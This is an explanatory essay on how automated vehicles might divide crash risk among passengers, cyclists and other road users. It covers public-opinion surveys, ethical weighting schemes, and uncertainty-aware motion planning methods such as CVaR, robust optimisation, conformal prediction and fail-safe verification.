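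Respondents mostly approved of vehicles that minimise deaths and wanted other people to have them, but for themselves they preferred a vehicle that gave its passengers more protection. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person gains by not cooperating. Governments often solve such problems by law, for example by requiring vaccination before children start school. But respondents disliked the idea of a law requiring vehicles to minimise deaths, and said it would make them less likely to buy one.

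Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring automated vehicles to minimise deaths in dilemmas could increase deaths overall by delaying a safer technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated vehicles would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and that the requirement would prevent another 10 a year. If the law delayed the vehicles by one year, the requirement would take 100 years to offset the 1,000 additional deaths. The argument depends on a long delay and a small benefit, and their surveys measured neither.

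The surveys also recorded only what people said about a product hardly anyone had used. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in buying intentions reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) likewise cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. The respondents were not necessarily representative of the US population, and the outcomes in the scenarios were certain. A buyer who has just read about being killed by their own car may react differently from one comparing two very small risks.

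### Replacing certain death with risk

Later studies used risks instead of certain deaths. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked participants in four experiments to program their own vehicle to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but their choices also depended on the risk of injury they thought the people involved faced.

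In Krügel and Uhl's German survey, people who imagined riding in the automated vehicle also moved it off the middle, away from the fuller car, which raised their own chance of dying. For each extra person in the fuller car, respondents moved the automated vehicle about 2.2 of the 99 steps further away when they imagined it empty and about 1.6 when they imagined riding in it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

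To check whether people had understood what they were giving up, Krügel and Uhl asked 108 of the original respondents where a passenger would be least likely to crash, and 92 percent correctly chose the middle. The researchers compare the original study's result to a fire, in which people may be more willing to rescue a child if they have a chance of surviving than if they are sure to die.

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the large majority weighed how deadly a crash would be as well as how likely it was, and preferences differed little between countries. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma disappears in everyday traffic.

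That conclusion probably goes too far. Krügel and Uhl's German respondents said where the vehicle should drive, not which vehicle they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents also approved of sacrificing passengers when they imagined being one, and the dilemma appeared only when they considered a purchase. The German result is therefore compatible with the earlier surveys. It is also too imprecise to rule out that passengers are noticeably more self-protective than observers. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the test with participants losing money whenever "their" vehicle crashes.

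The two studies by Krügel and Uhl are also relevant to whether cyclists deserve extra weight. In Germany, respondents gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although a collision would have killed everyone in either case. The difference could have been due to chance. In the eight-country study, respondents gave cyclists no extra protection beyond what their greater vulnerability called for.

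### An option to treat people equally

Surveys that force people to favour one side can produce preferences they would not otherwise express. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this using dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine survey, but with an added option to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share of people who preferred to save those of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 percent, according to Hölzer. When the two sides differed in age, 61.1 percent chose equal treatment.

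The result on the number of lives matters most for a planner that minimises total harm. Hölzer says that 81.6 percent chose equal treatment here and that Paulo and Kirchmair's book reversed the figures. If so, Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that 76 percent would sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians may partly reflect the lack of an equal-treatment option. The preference for sparing people who had obeyed the traffic rules held up better, since 53.1 percent still chose it when equal treatment was an option.

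This is hard to turn into a policy because a vehicle always has to do something, and "equal treatment" could mean several things. In the cyclist example, giving everyone's risk equal weight slightly favours the close pass, while giving everyone a similar amount of risk favours the wide one. Equal treatment could also mean ignoring how many people are on each side, or always braking in a straight line. The percentages do not show which meaning respondents had in mind.

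### Risk from another road user's viewpoint

Equal treatment also depends on whose estimate of the risk the planner uses. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues try to account for differences in what two road users know and how badly a collision would hurt each.

The researchers built a planner that can minimise any of three risk costs:

Egoistic: *J*ₑ = (*w*/*N*) × sum of *γR*, with *R* from the automated vehicle's viewpoint

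Altruistic: *J*ₐ = (*w*/*N*) × sum of *γR*, with *R* from the other road user's viewpoint

Collective: *J* = (*J*ₑ + *J*ₐ) / 2

Each sum covers all *N* other road users and every moment of the plan. The factor *γ* adjusts how much each moment counts, and the weight *w* balances risk against keeping to the intended path and speed.

The planner models another driver's viewpoint by assuming that the driver expects the automated vehicle to follow its planned path, with some uncertainty. The more uncertain the driver is, the more of the road they think the vehicle might occupy. In one simulated merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers' uncertainty was low, but slowed down and used a larger gap further back when it was moderate or high. At a T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the collective and altruistic planners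 let the car go first.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded traffic on a US motorway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and once at low, moderate and high uncertainty with each of the other two costs. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner accepted 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk for its own vehicle and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. These percentages are relative to different baselines, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net change in risk. But the collective planner's total risk cost was equal to or lower than the egoistic planner's at every level of uncertainty.

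Passengers lost little time with the collective cost. At the T-junctions, the vehicle travelled 52.3 metres on average with the egoistic cost and between 51.7 and 52.0 metres with the collective one. With the altruistic cost and high uncertainty, it travelled only 46.4 metres.

The altruistic planner had the worst total. It put its own vehicle at much more risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did. This may be due more to the information it ignored than to the priority it gave other people. When the planner calculates risk from another driver's viewpoint, it treats that driver's predicted path as certain, because drivers presumably know where they are going. The altruistic planner therefore ignores the automated vehicle's uncertainty about where the other driver will go. A planner that used all the available information but gave other people's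 injuries more weight might do better.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulated traffic followed fixed paths. A real driver who has not noticed the automated vehicle may move into its way, or may brake or swerve on seeing it too late, but the simulated drivers did none of these things. The fall in other people's risk is therefore a fall in the planner's estimate of the risk from their point of view, not in collisions. There is still a reason to count this kind of risk, since frightening other drivers harms them and startled drivers can cause crashes.

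Tolksdorf and colleagues also assumed the same level of uncertainty for everyone in a scenario. On a real road, one driver may have seen the vehicle and another may not, and a planner that confused the two could merge aggressively in front of the driver who hadn't seen the vehicle.

Differences in injury mattered less than the argument implies. The researchers' energy-based severity formula gave such different results from the two viewpoints that they kept one of the speeds the same when switching between them. They expect a better formula to make the two risks differ more. The formula also ignores how many people are on board, so it would give an empty delivery vehicle as much protection as a full minibus. Because 80 percent of the scenarios were T-junctions, the results may not apply to a street full of pedestrians.

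### Letting the owner decide

The collective cost gives the two viewpoints equal weight, but a designer could choose any other ratio. In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed leaving this choice to the passenger, through a control they called the "ethical knob". Its settings range from putting other people first to putting the vehicle's passengers first, with everyone counted equally in the middle. They designed it for unavoidable accidents, but a similar control could set the weight given to the passenger in ordinary driving.

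In the cyclist example, suppose the passenger's risk has a weight of *k* and everyone else's has a weight of 1. Suppose also that waiting would take too long and the planner minimizes only total weighted risk. That total is 20*k* + 32 for the wide pass (20 for the oncoming driver and 12 for the cyclist) and 4*k* + 46 for the close pass (4 and 42), so the vehicle passes close whenever *k* is above 0.875. An owner who turned the knob from 0.8 to 0.9 might not notice the difference, but the change would cut their own risk by 16 per 100,000 and raise the cyclist's by 30.

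One argument for the knob is that drivers already decide how much danger to accept for themselves, so someone who wants to take on more risk to protect others should perhaps be able to. Another is that the knob makes it clearer who chose the setting. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of an algorithm is to blame for the harm it causes. With a knob, the buyer might more often be to blame.

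However, the knob lets people reduce their own risk at the expense of others who have not agreed, which Hansson's questions are meant to reveal. It can also lead to the social dilemma. Suppose a protective setting lowers its user's yearly risk by 1 in a million but raises other people's combined risk by 3 in a million. Each owner is safer choosing it, whatever the others do. But if everyone owns such a vehicle and chooses this setting, each person's yearly risk rises by an average of 2 in a million overall. People who never travel by car bear the added risk without getting any of the protection.

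A knob that ranged only from treating everyone equally to giving priority to people outside the car would avoid this problem. But the person who sets it may be putting another passenger at risk, such as a child in the back seat. In a robotaxi, the owner is a company and the passenger may change every 20 minutes.

### Letting the manufacturer decide

If nobody else sets the weights, the manufacturer does so by default. This has practical advantages because its engineers know what the sensors and brakes can do and can test all the settings together. Every vehicle then behaves consistently, so other road users can predict its behavior more easily.

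Manufacturers sell to passengers, not to the people their cars might hit, so a company that gave everyone's safety equal weight could lose customers to one that quietly favoured its passengers. Legal liability and bad publicity discourage this favouritism, though a slight shift in risk is hard to detect in any single crash. Bonnefon and colleagues describe three aims that manufacturers and regulators must reconcile: being consistent, avoiding public outrage and not discouraging buyers.

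Hölzer warns that a system designed to minimise the number of crashes could still move risk from people in vehicles to vulnerable road users. Overall safety figures may not show this shift. Companies A and B, with 94 deaths each, would look identical in a table of totals. Regulators could reveal the shift by requiring separate figures for people inside and outside the vehicles, but they would still have to decide which division of risk is acceptable. Krügel and Uhl point out that Google's patents on weighing risks do not specify how the harm values are set or who sets them.

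### Letting the public decide

*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) argues that society should set the weights in an explicit goal function, a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is. Engineers would remain responsible for how well the vehicle perceives the road and plans its movements. Regulators would oversee the goal function, so engineers would not have to redesign everything else if public values changed.

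The goal function would follow "augmented utilitarianism", a framework that Aliman and Kester had developed earlier. Like utilitarianism, it aims to minimise harm, but it takes into account not only outcomes but also who acts and with what intention, what kind of action it is, and how people experience it. Two trajectories with the same risk of injury could therefore get different scores if one broke the law or frightened a pedestrian.

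Gros and colleagues propose a two-step process for finding out what should count. Researchers first list attributes, which so far include physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle. Members of the public then rank these attributes in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explain their choices and add anything that is missing. Researchers repeat the process as values change, and regulators check that the results comply with the law.

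Asking for reasons improves on the Moral Machine survey, which, as Gros and colleagues note, could not show whether people spared children because children are vulnerable or because they have lived less of their lives. The first reason would also favor protecting a frail person of 80, while the second would not. An explicit goal function would also express the protection of passengers as a number that anyone could look up and dispute.

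However, a ranking does not supply the weights. If people rank physical damage above legality, that does not determine how much extra risk would justify crossing a solid line. Gros and colleagues do not present a finished goal function, so it is unclear how they would turn rankings into weights. They also expect a sufficiently large and representative sample to produce a complete list of attributes. This seems optimistic, because people can only name what occurs to them, and few would think of the empty passenger seats that biased the Munich group's crash data.

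Gros and colleagues' framework rests on two moral positions, that harm should be minimised and that public opinion should define harm. Someone who believes in absolute rights could reject them. Gros and colleagues nevertheless call the framework "non-normative" because its values come from society rather than from a moral theory.

### Whether a survey can justify a policy

Krügel and Uhl give a philosophical reason for relying on public judgements. They suggest that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could implement the agreement that contract-based ethics requires. People would make these judgements calmly and in advance, without the self-interest of a driver in a hurry, and would then be bound by their own principles when the vehicle drives.

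The average of people's preferences can be a position that none of them chose. If half the population wants the vehicle 50 steps from the fuller car and the other half wants 70, the average is 60. Those who bear the most risk could still reasonably reject it. A majority of drivers could also sincerely prefer a rule that is unfair to cyclists.

Hölzer adds that surveys can show how people judge, but not whether their judgments are right. He also wants survey questions to match what vehicles can do. Krügel and Uhl's respondents knew how many people were in each car, but present systems can't always detect this. A policy based on their answers might require vehicles to communicate with each other or act on guesses.

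In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair try to meet the first objection by combining several kinds of support. They build on Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane's method of collective reflective equilibrium in practice, in which a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, surveys and moral theories both give conflicting answers on whether to favour the young, so the right to equal treatment is used to rule it out. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* similarly calls for a mix of ethically grounded and socially shared principles.

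This is more defensible than following a survey alone, but Hölzer objects that the method doesn't specify how to balance preferences against theories. The tie-breaker can rule out some policies without selecting one of those that remain. For example, a right to equal treatment rules out giving old people a lower weight, but it doesn't determine whether the passenger's weight should be 0.8 or 0.9, and that difference is enough to change how the vehicle passes the cyclist.

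Surveys are more useful for testing a proposed policy than for justifying it. They can show that the public rejects an assumption engineers made, such as that avoiding collisions is all that matters. But they can also miss some of the people at risk. Krügel and Uhl's German sample included no one under 18 or over 69, and 78 percent of the respondents drove at least twice a week. The popular vote that Krügel and Uhl suggest as a way of training the software would normally exclude children too.

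## Planning when the probabilities may be wrong

Every way of dividing risk relies on the planner's estimates, which can be badly wrong. In the cyclist example, the estimated total risk per 100,000 is 52 for the wide pass and 50 for the close one, so a planner that minimises total risk would choose the close pass. If collisions with the cyclist are actually ten times as likely as the planner predicts, the totals are 160 for the wide pass and 428 for the close one, which makes the chosen pass more than two and a half times as risky as the alternative.

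A designer can allow for this error without knowing whether it has occurred. If there is a 10 percent chance of it, and the estimates are otherwise right, the expected totals are

Wide pass: 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 160 = 62.8

Close pass: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 428 = 87.8

Even a 1 percent chance of the error makes the wide pass slightly better.

The answer depends on which errors the designer considers. If collisions with the oncoming car are ten times more likely instead, the total is 412 for the wide pass and 122 for the close one. If both kinds of collision are ten times more likely, the totals are 520 and 500, so the close pass has the lower total, as it did under the original estimates. A planner that guards only against errors in the probability of hitting the cyclist therefore moves risk from her to the people in the cars.

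Errors of this size are easy to make because collisions are so rare. Suppose the car leaves the cyclist a 1.2-metre gap, and the software predicts her sideways position with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Under a normal distribution, the chance that she closes the gap is about 3 in 100,000. If the true standard deviation is 0.4 metres, the chance is about 135 in 100,000, more than 40 times higher.

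### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from sensor noise, which makes the measured position of a cyclist vary slightly between readings. Engineers can measure this noise and include it in the calculation. Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, distinguish such "data uncertainty" from "model uncertainty", which comes from gaps in what a neural network has learned. A network trained only on cars may misjudge the position of a motorcycle without its output indicating any uncertainty.

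Predictions can also fail when the sensors work perfectly, for example when a cyclist turns without signalling.

Hidden road users are harder to allow for, because a child behind a parked van isn't on the planner's list of objects. One remedy is to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) translates German traffic rules into logic, including a speed limit that depends on the field of view.

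People also react to the vehicle. A driver who sees it pulling out may brake, and a pedestrian may step back. A forecast that ignores these reactions will then be wrong, even if it correctly predicts what people would have done otherwise. Reactions can also change over the years. If pedestrians learn that automated vehicles always stop, more of them may step out, and estimates based on older data will be too low.

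### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory will break a safety condition:

P(*g*(*x*, *ξ*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *α*

Here *x* is the trajectory and *ξ* stands for everything uncertain, such as where the cyclist will be. The function *g* is zero or negative when the condition holds, and *α* is the highest permitted probability of breaking it. If *α* is 0.0005 for hitting the cyclist, the planner may pass wide, where the probability of a collision is 0.0002, but not close, where it is 0.0007.

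This guarantee holds only if the predicted distribution is right. If collisions with the cyclist are ten times more likely than predicted, the wide pass has a collision probability of 0.002, four times the limit, and the calculation does not show the error.

Chance constraints are also hard to compute. According to *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026), such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Many planners assume normal distributions to simplify the calculation, but Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that real driving doesn't follow them. Sampling possible futures avoids the assumption, but a collision with a probability of 0.0002 appears only about once in 5,000 samples.

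### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint doesn't account for how badly a trajectory breaks the condition. Suppose the software predicts ten equally likely paths for the cyclist, and the car can pass her in two ways. The first leaves a gap of 1.5 metres in eight of the paths, 0.4 metres in the ninth and 0.2 metres in the tenth. The second differs only in the tenth, where the car and the cyclist overlap by 0.6 metres. Both satisfy a rule that allows a 20 percent chance of a gap under half a metre, although the second has a predicted 10 percent chance of hitting her and the first has none.

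Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst cases. For the worst 20 percent, it is a gap of 0.3 metres on the first pass and an overlap of 0.1 metres on the other. For a loss *L*, where higher is worse, and a worst share *α*, the general formula is

CVaR(*L*) = min over *z* of { *z* + E[max(*L* − *z*, 0)] / *α* }

E is the average over all outcomes. The best *z* is the threshold at which the worst share of outcomes begins, and the fraction adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed it.

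If the average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is within a limit, the probability of exceeding that limit is at most 10 percent. Limiting CVaR is therefore a stricter substitute for a chance constraint, and usually easier to compute. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a planner that samples several futures, sorts them by how far each falls short of the safe distance, and averages the worst. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) uses CVaR in a safety constraint for vulnerable road users. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds an adjustable allowance for extra risk, so the controller may still have an option when it can't meet the strict limit.

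These planners apply CVaR to distances or similar safety margins. Applying it directly to injuries can leave the ranking of options unchanged, which is a good reason not to do so. When the chance of any injury is below 10 percent, the worst 10 percent of outcomes includes every injury and many harmless journeys, so the CVaR is exactly ten times the expected harm. In the cyclist example, it would be 520 for the wide pass and 500 for the close one, compared with expected harms of 52 and 50.

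CVaR makes a real difference when the planner applies it to its own possible errors. If there is a 10 percent chance that collisions with the cyclist are ten times as likely as the planner estimates, the worst tenth of cases are those in which its estimate is wrong. The planner would then compare 160 with 428 and pass wide. But someone must first think of the error and give it a probability.

### Planning for a whole range of distributions

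Distributionally robust optimisation avoids relying on a single distribution. The planner considers a set *D* of distributions that might be true and requires the trajectory to be safe under the worst of them:

max over *P* in *D* of CVaR(*L* under *P*) ≤ 0

The guarantee holds if the true distribution belongs to the set. A larger set makes this more likely but forces the vehicle to be more cautious. In *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), which describes a controller for avoiding obstacles, the condition becomes

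*σ*/*ε* + CVaR(*L*) ≤ 0

where *σ* sets the size of the set and *ε* is the permitted probability of a violation. If *σ* is one centimetre, the extra margin is 10 centimetres at an *ε* of 10 percent and a full metre at 1 percent. At the tiny probabilities that matter on the road, even a small doubt about the distribution can demand an impossible margin.

Ham and Ahn let the size of the set depend on how uncertain the network is. For each coordinate of an obstacle's position, the network estimates the position itself, the sensor noise and its own doubt about both. The planner then treats the obstacle as larger than it appears, adding to each side

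*h* = (*μ*max − *μ*min)/2 + *δσ*max

The first part covers doubt about where the centre is. The second covers noise, and *δ* depends on how much of the worst tail the planner considers. Unfamiliar objects get a wider margin than familiar ones.

They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with a network trained only on cars. The obstacle was a car in the familiar condition and a motorcycle in the unfamiliar one, where they also mounted the lidar at a different height. The table shows the results of 100 runs per method. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its destination without a collision.

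| Method | Familiar: success | Familiar: collision | Unfamiliar: success | Unfamiliar: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR | 93% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| Robust, set of fixed size | 29% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| Robust, set sized by the network's doubt | 100% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

CVaR alone did not prevent collisions with the motorcycle, because it averaged the worst cases of a distribution that was wrong. Such errors are a moral concern because they most endanger people who seldom appear in the training data, who may include users of wheelchairs, cargo bikes or mobility scooters. A margin that grows with the network's estimated uncertainty would give these people more room, provided that the estimate rises when they are present. The test is weak evidence that it will, because it used only one type of unfamiliar obstacle. All the obstacles were also stationary,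 so the test doesn't cover errors in predicting what people will do next.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects a planner by measuring its past errors, and it doesn't require the predicted distribution to be right. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, use it to put a lower limit on the gap between the vehicle and other road users.

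They first let the planner choose trajectories in *n* recorded drives. For each drive, they subtract the gap that would actually have occurred from the gap the planner predicted. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *η*), rounded up

where *η* is the permitted failure rate. With 150 drives and a failure rate of 10 percent, this is the 136th error. On a new drive, the planner subtracts that error from its predicted gap. The actual gap will be at least as large as the result with a probability of at least 90 percent.

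The proof assumes that the new drive comes from the same population as the recorded ones, so that its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The theorem therefore requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. The planner must also stay the same, so a manufacturer that changed its software would need to repeat the calibration.

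Chang and Ahmed tested the method on 300 drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. When the planner used only the most likely future, the correction was 1.43 metres at a failure rate of 10 percent, and 68.7 percent of trajectories still had a guaranteed gap of zero or more. When the planner used the CVaR of sampled futures, the correction fell to 3 centimetres and the share rose to 87.3 percent. CVaR already allows for bad outcomes where they are plausible, so it needs a much smaller correction. The limits held in 93.3 to 96.7 percent of the test drives.

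Halving the failure rate to 5 percent raised the correction for the most likely future to 3.66 metres, about the width of a traffic lane. Lower failure rates also require more data, because the method gives no usable correction with fewer than (1 − *η*)/*η* drives, where *η* is the failure rate. That minimum is 9 drives for a failure rate of 10 percent and 99,999 for one in 100,000.

The guarantee is also an average over all drives. If cyclists appeared in 5 percent of them, the limit could fail every time a cyclist was present and still hold 95 percent of the time overall. Calibrating separately for cyclists would fix this, given enough recordings. The guarantee also doesn't cover how people would react to the trajectory the planner chose, because the people in the recordings were responding to the car that made the recording.

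Chang and Ahmed don't claim that the guarantee holds for a vehicle that keeps replanning as it drives. They did test a simplified, uncalibrated version in 50 simulated scenarios, where it overrode the original planner in 6.8 percent of planning steps. The smallest gap grew by less than two centimetres on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Reachable sets and a fallback manoeuvre

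Another approach uses no probabilities. The software calculates every position that each road user could legally reach, and the vehicle stays out of all of them. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

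Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain how this works. An ordinary planner first proposes a trajectory. If *V*(*t*) is the space the vehicle would occupy at time *t*, and *O*(*t*) is all the space that others could legally occupy, the trajectory is safe for as long as

*V*(*t*) ∩ *O*(*t*) = ∅

that is, for as long as the two have no point in common. The software then finds the last moment at which the vehicle could still escape, and from there it plans a fallback manoeuvre that ends in a lastingly safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.

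The vehicle may follow the proposed trajectory only up to that moment, and only if the fallback exists. While it drives, it looks for a new trajectory with its own fallback. If it can't find one in time, it carries out the old fallback, which it has already checked. A vehicle that starts in a safe state therefore always has a safe manoeuvre available, as long as the assumptions hold.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 test drives in a BMW 7 Series. In one test, a deliberately bad planner proposed random speeds and swerves towards a foam car, and the fallback stopped the vehicle in front of it. In another, the vehicle swerved into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian.

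The researchers also tested how often the system would interfere in normal traffic, using recordings of a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, it would have used a fallback in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64 percent. Slightly under half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Most of the others occurred because the software had no information about who had right of way. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 percent.

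The guarantee mostly does not cover people who break the rules, although the prediction can adjust to some misbehaviour once the vehicle has observed it. Pek and Althoff criticise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for assuming that others will follow common-sense rules, but their own method has a similar weakness. It also depends on physical limits that someone has to choose. In the test drives, the method assumed that pedestrians would move at no more than 2 metres per second (7.2 km/h), which is slower than a running child.

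Legal safety also does little to determine how risk is divided. If the cyclist would have to break a rule to hit the car on either pass, both passes count as safe, and the criterion does not favor the one that gives her more room. The planner can use a cost function to choose among the trajectories that meet this criterion.

Lin and colleagues apply the same kind of check to a large language model. The model ranks three manoeuvres based on a description of the traffic, and the software runs the first one that passes. In one example, a user had asked the car to drive faster as it approached a junction. The model's first two suggestions involved moving to the right-hand lane and would have led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the current lane, avoided a collision but broke traffic rules, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. When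 the check included those rules, none of the manoeuvres passed, so the car used its fallback and stopped.

In 800 recorded urban scenarios, at least one of the three suggestions was safe 99.8 percent of the time, and the fallback covered the rest. However, a manoeuvre counted as safe if it avoided the paths that other road users actually took, which is a weaker test than avoiding every path they could legally have taken.

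### The freezing robot problem

If a planner had to avoid every place that a pedestrian might reach, it would have to slow down for each person on the pavement, and on a busy street it would find no permitted path. For example, someone standing on the kerb who can walk at 2 metres per second could reach any point across a seven-metre-wide street within 3.5 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about as long to stop.

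In Ham and Ahn's results with a familiar obstacle, the robust method with a fixed set had no collisions but reached its destination in only 29 percent of runs. They attribute the low completion rate partly to excessive caution and partly to an approximation that left the planner's equations without a solution.

Standing still can cause harm too. A vehicle that stops without an obvious reason may cause a crash behind it, and impatient drivers may overtake dangerously. Stopping also delays people who did not choose the planner, such as passengers on a bus behind the vehicle.

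Better predictions reduce the problem but don't remove it. In dense traffic, a driver joining a full lane moves over gradually, and someone makes room. A planner that treats other people's paths as fixed finds no gap and waits, even if its forecast of each path is accurate. But a planner that assumes others will make room is dangerous when they don't.

A fallback manoeuvre helps because the vehicle needs an escape route only for the next few seconds, not a guarantee for the whole journey. Yang and colleagues add a planner that learns how each nearby driver behaves. It starts with a small range of likely accelerations for each driver and widens the range whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside it. It then plans two trajectories together, one for normal progress and one that stays clear of the other vehicles for any accelerations within the learned ranges. They report faster and more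 comfortable driving than with overly cautious methods, both in simulations and in real-world experiments.

A planner that learns the range of a driver's behavior from observation can be less cautious because it assumes that people will keep driving as they have so far. But a driver who has been calm for ten seconds may still brake hard, and the learned range would not include hard braking until it happened. Yang and colleagues note that designers can include the worst case from the start, which restores the stronger guarantee but also much of the caution.

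### Learning from rare dangers

A related problem is that a planner trained by trial and error may learn little from dangerous moments because they are so rare. Li and Okhrin address this in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. Their software chooses a sideways position, a speed and a planning time of up to two seconds, and a conventional controller then steers the vehicle.

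During training, the software earns rewards for progress, a suitable speed and reaching its destination. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Separately, it receives a cost for risk, which combines the Munich planner's three principles in the ethical mode and counts only the automated vehicle's own risk in the selfish mode. The software must earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total expected cost *C* below a limit *η*:

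max over policies, min over *λ* ≥ 0, of reward − *λ*(*C* − *η*)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *λ* is the penalty for exceeding the limit. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is within it.

The software also stores its past experiences and learns from them repeatedly. Li and Okhrin make it revisit an experience more often if its prediction of the reward or the cost was far off, so it revisits rare dangers more often than uneventful moments.

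They trained each version on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average calculated risks with the strictest cost limit, 0.6. The standard version had no risk cost.

| Version | Risk to the automated vehicle | Risk to other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Ethical, without extra attention to rare dangers | 0.049 | 0.165 |

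As in the Munich simulations, most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. The extra attention to rare dangers also seems to matter, since without it the ethical version posed more than twice as much risk to others. The difference between the ethical and selfish versions is less certain because results varied greatly between scenarios.

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the automated vehicle. With the loosest limit, however, the selfish version had a lower risk to itself than the ethical version (0.025 against 0.031). The comparison may also be uneven. Both versions use the same numerical limits, but the ethical cost includes more factors, so the same limit may require safer driving from the ethical version.

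In one scenario, the vehicle follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard version tries to squeeze past, while the ethical version stays behind. Staying behind is sensible here, but one case isn't enough to tell good judgement from a general reluctance to overtake.

The study leaves out many of the errors that a real vehicle would face. It assumes reliable sensors, and its cost calculation uses the actual future paths of pedestrians and cyclists with some noise added. It also measures success largely with the same risk formula used in training, which does not count many near misses. The limit applies to the average cost, so it guarantees nothing about a particular journey.

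### Testing a choice under other weights

The weights in a cost function may be wrong too, and more sensor data won't correct them. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, call this "ethical uncertainty", which arises because people's values differ, change with the situation and allow several reasonable interpretations, even when they are written down. They argue that a system should learn people's preferences and negotiate between them while it operates, within limits set by law and safety, rather than follow one ethical theory that its designers fixed in advance.

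In their example, a drone that monitors the environment has time to balance the quality of its data against the privacy of people living nearby. A car passing a cyclist has only a fraction of a second and cannot consult her. People on the road also need to predict what a vehicle will do, which would be harder if its priorities kept changing. For driving, it makes more sense to examine the disagreement beforehand.

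One way is to test whether a choice survives other weights. The ethical knob gives the passenger's risk a weight of *k*, and with the original estimates the car passes wide only when *k* is below 0.875. With a 10 percent chance that collisions with the cyclist are ten times likelier, the weighted totals become

Wide pass: 20*k* + 42.8

Close pass: 4*k* + 83.8

When the plan allows for errors in the probabilities, the wide pass is better for any *k* below about 2.6. The moral disagreement then matters less, because someone who counts the passenger equally and someone who counts the passenger double can agree on the wide pass.

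The vehicle's choice sometimes changes with the weight given to each person's risk. In one of the T-junction simulations in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the vehicle turned ahead of an approaching car or waited for it depending on whose risk it counted. Designers can vary the weights to find which decisions need a public justification, but they can't use this test to make those decisions. The result also depends on the range of weights they try, since almost any choice would change under some conceivable weight.

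### Expected moral value

Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017), propose treating moral theories somewhat like possible states of the world. A designer gives each theory a probability *p* of being correct and works out the value *V* that an action has on that theory. The expected moral value of the action is

*p*₁*V*₁ + *p*₂*V*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*V*ₙ

and the designer chooses the action for which this is highest. A theory that the designer thinks is probably wrong can still decide the matter if a great deal is at stake on it.

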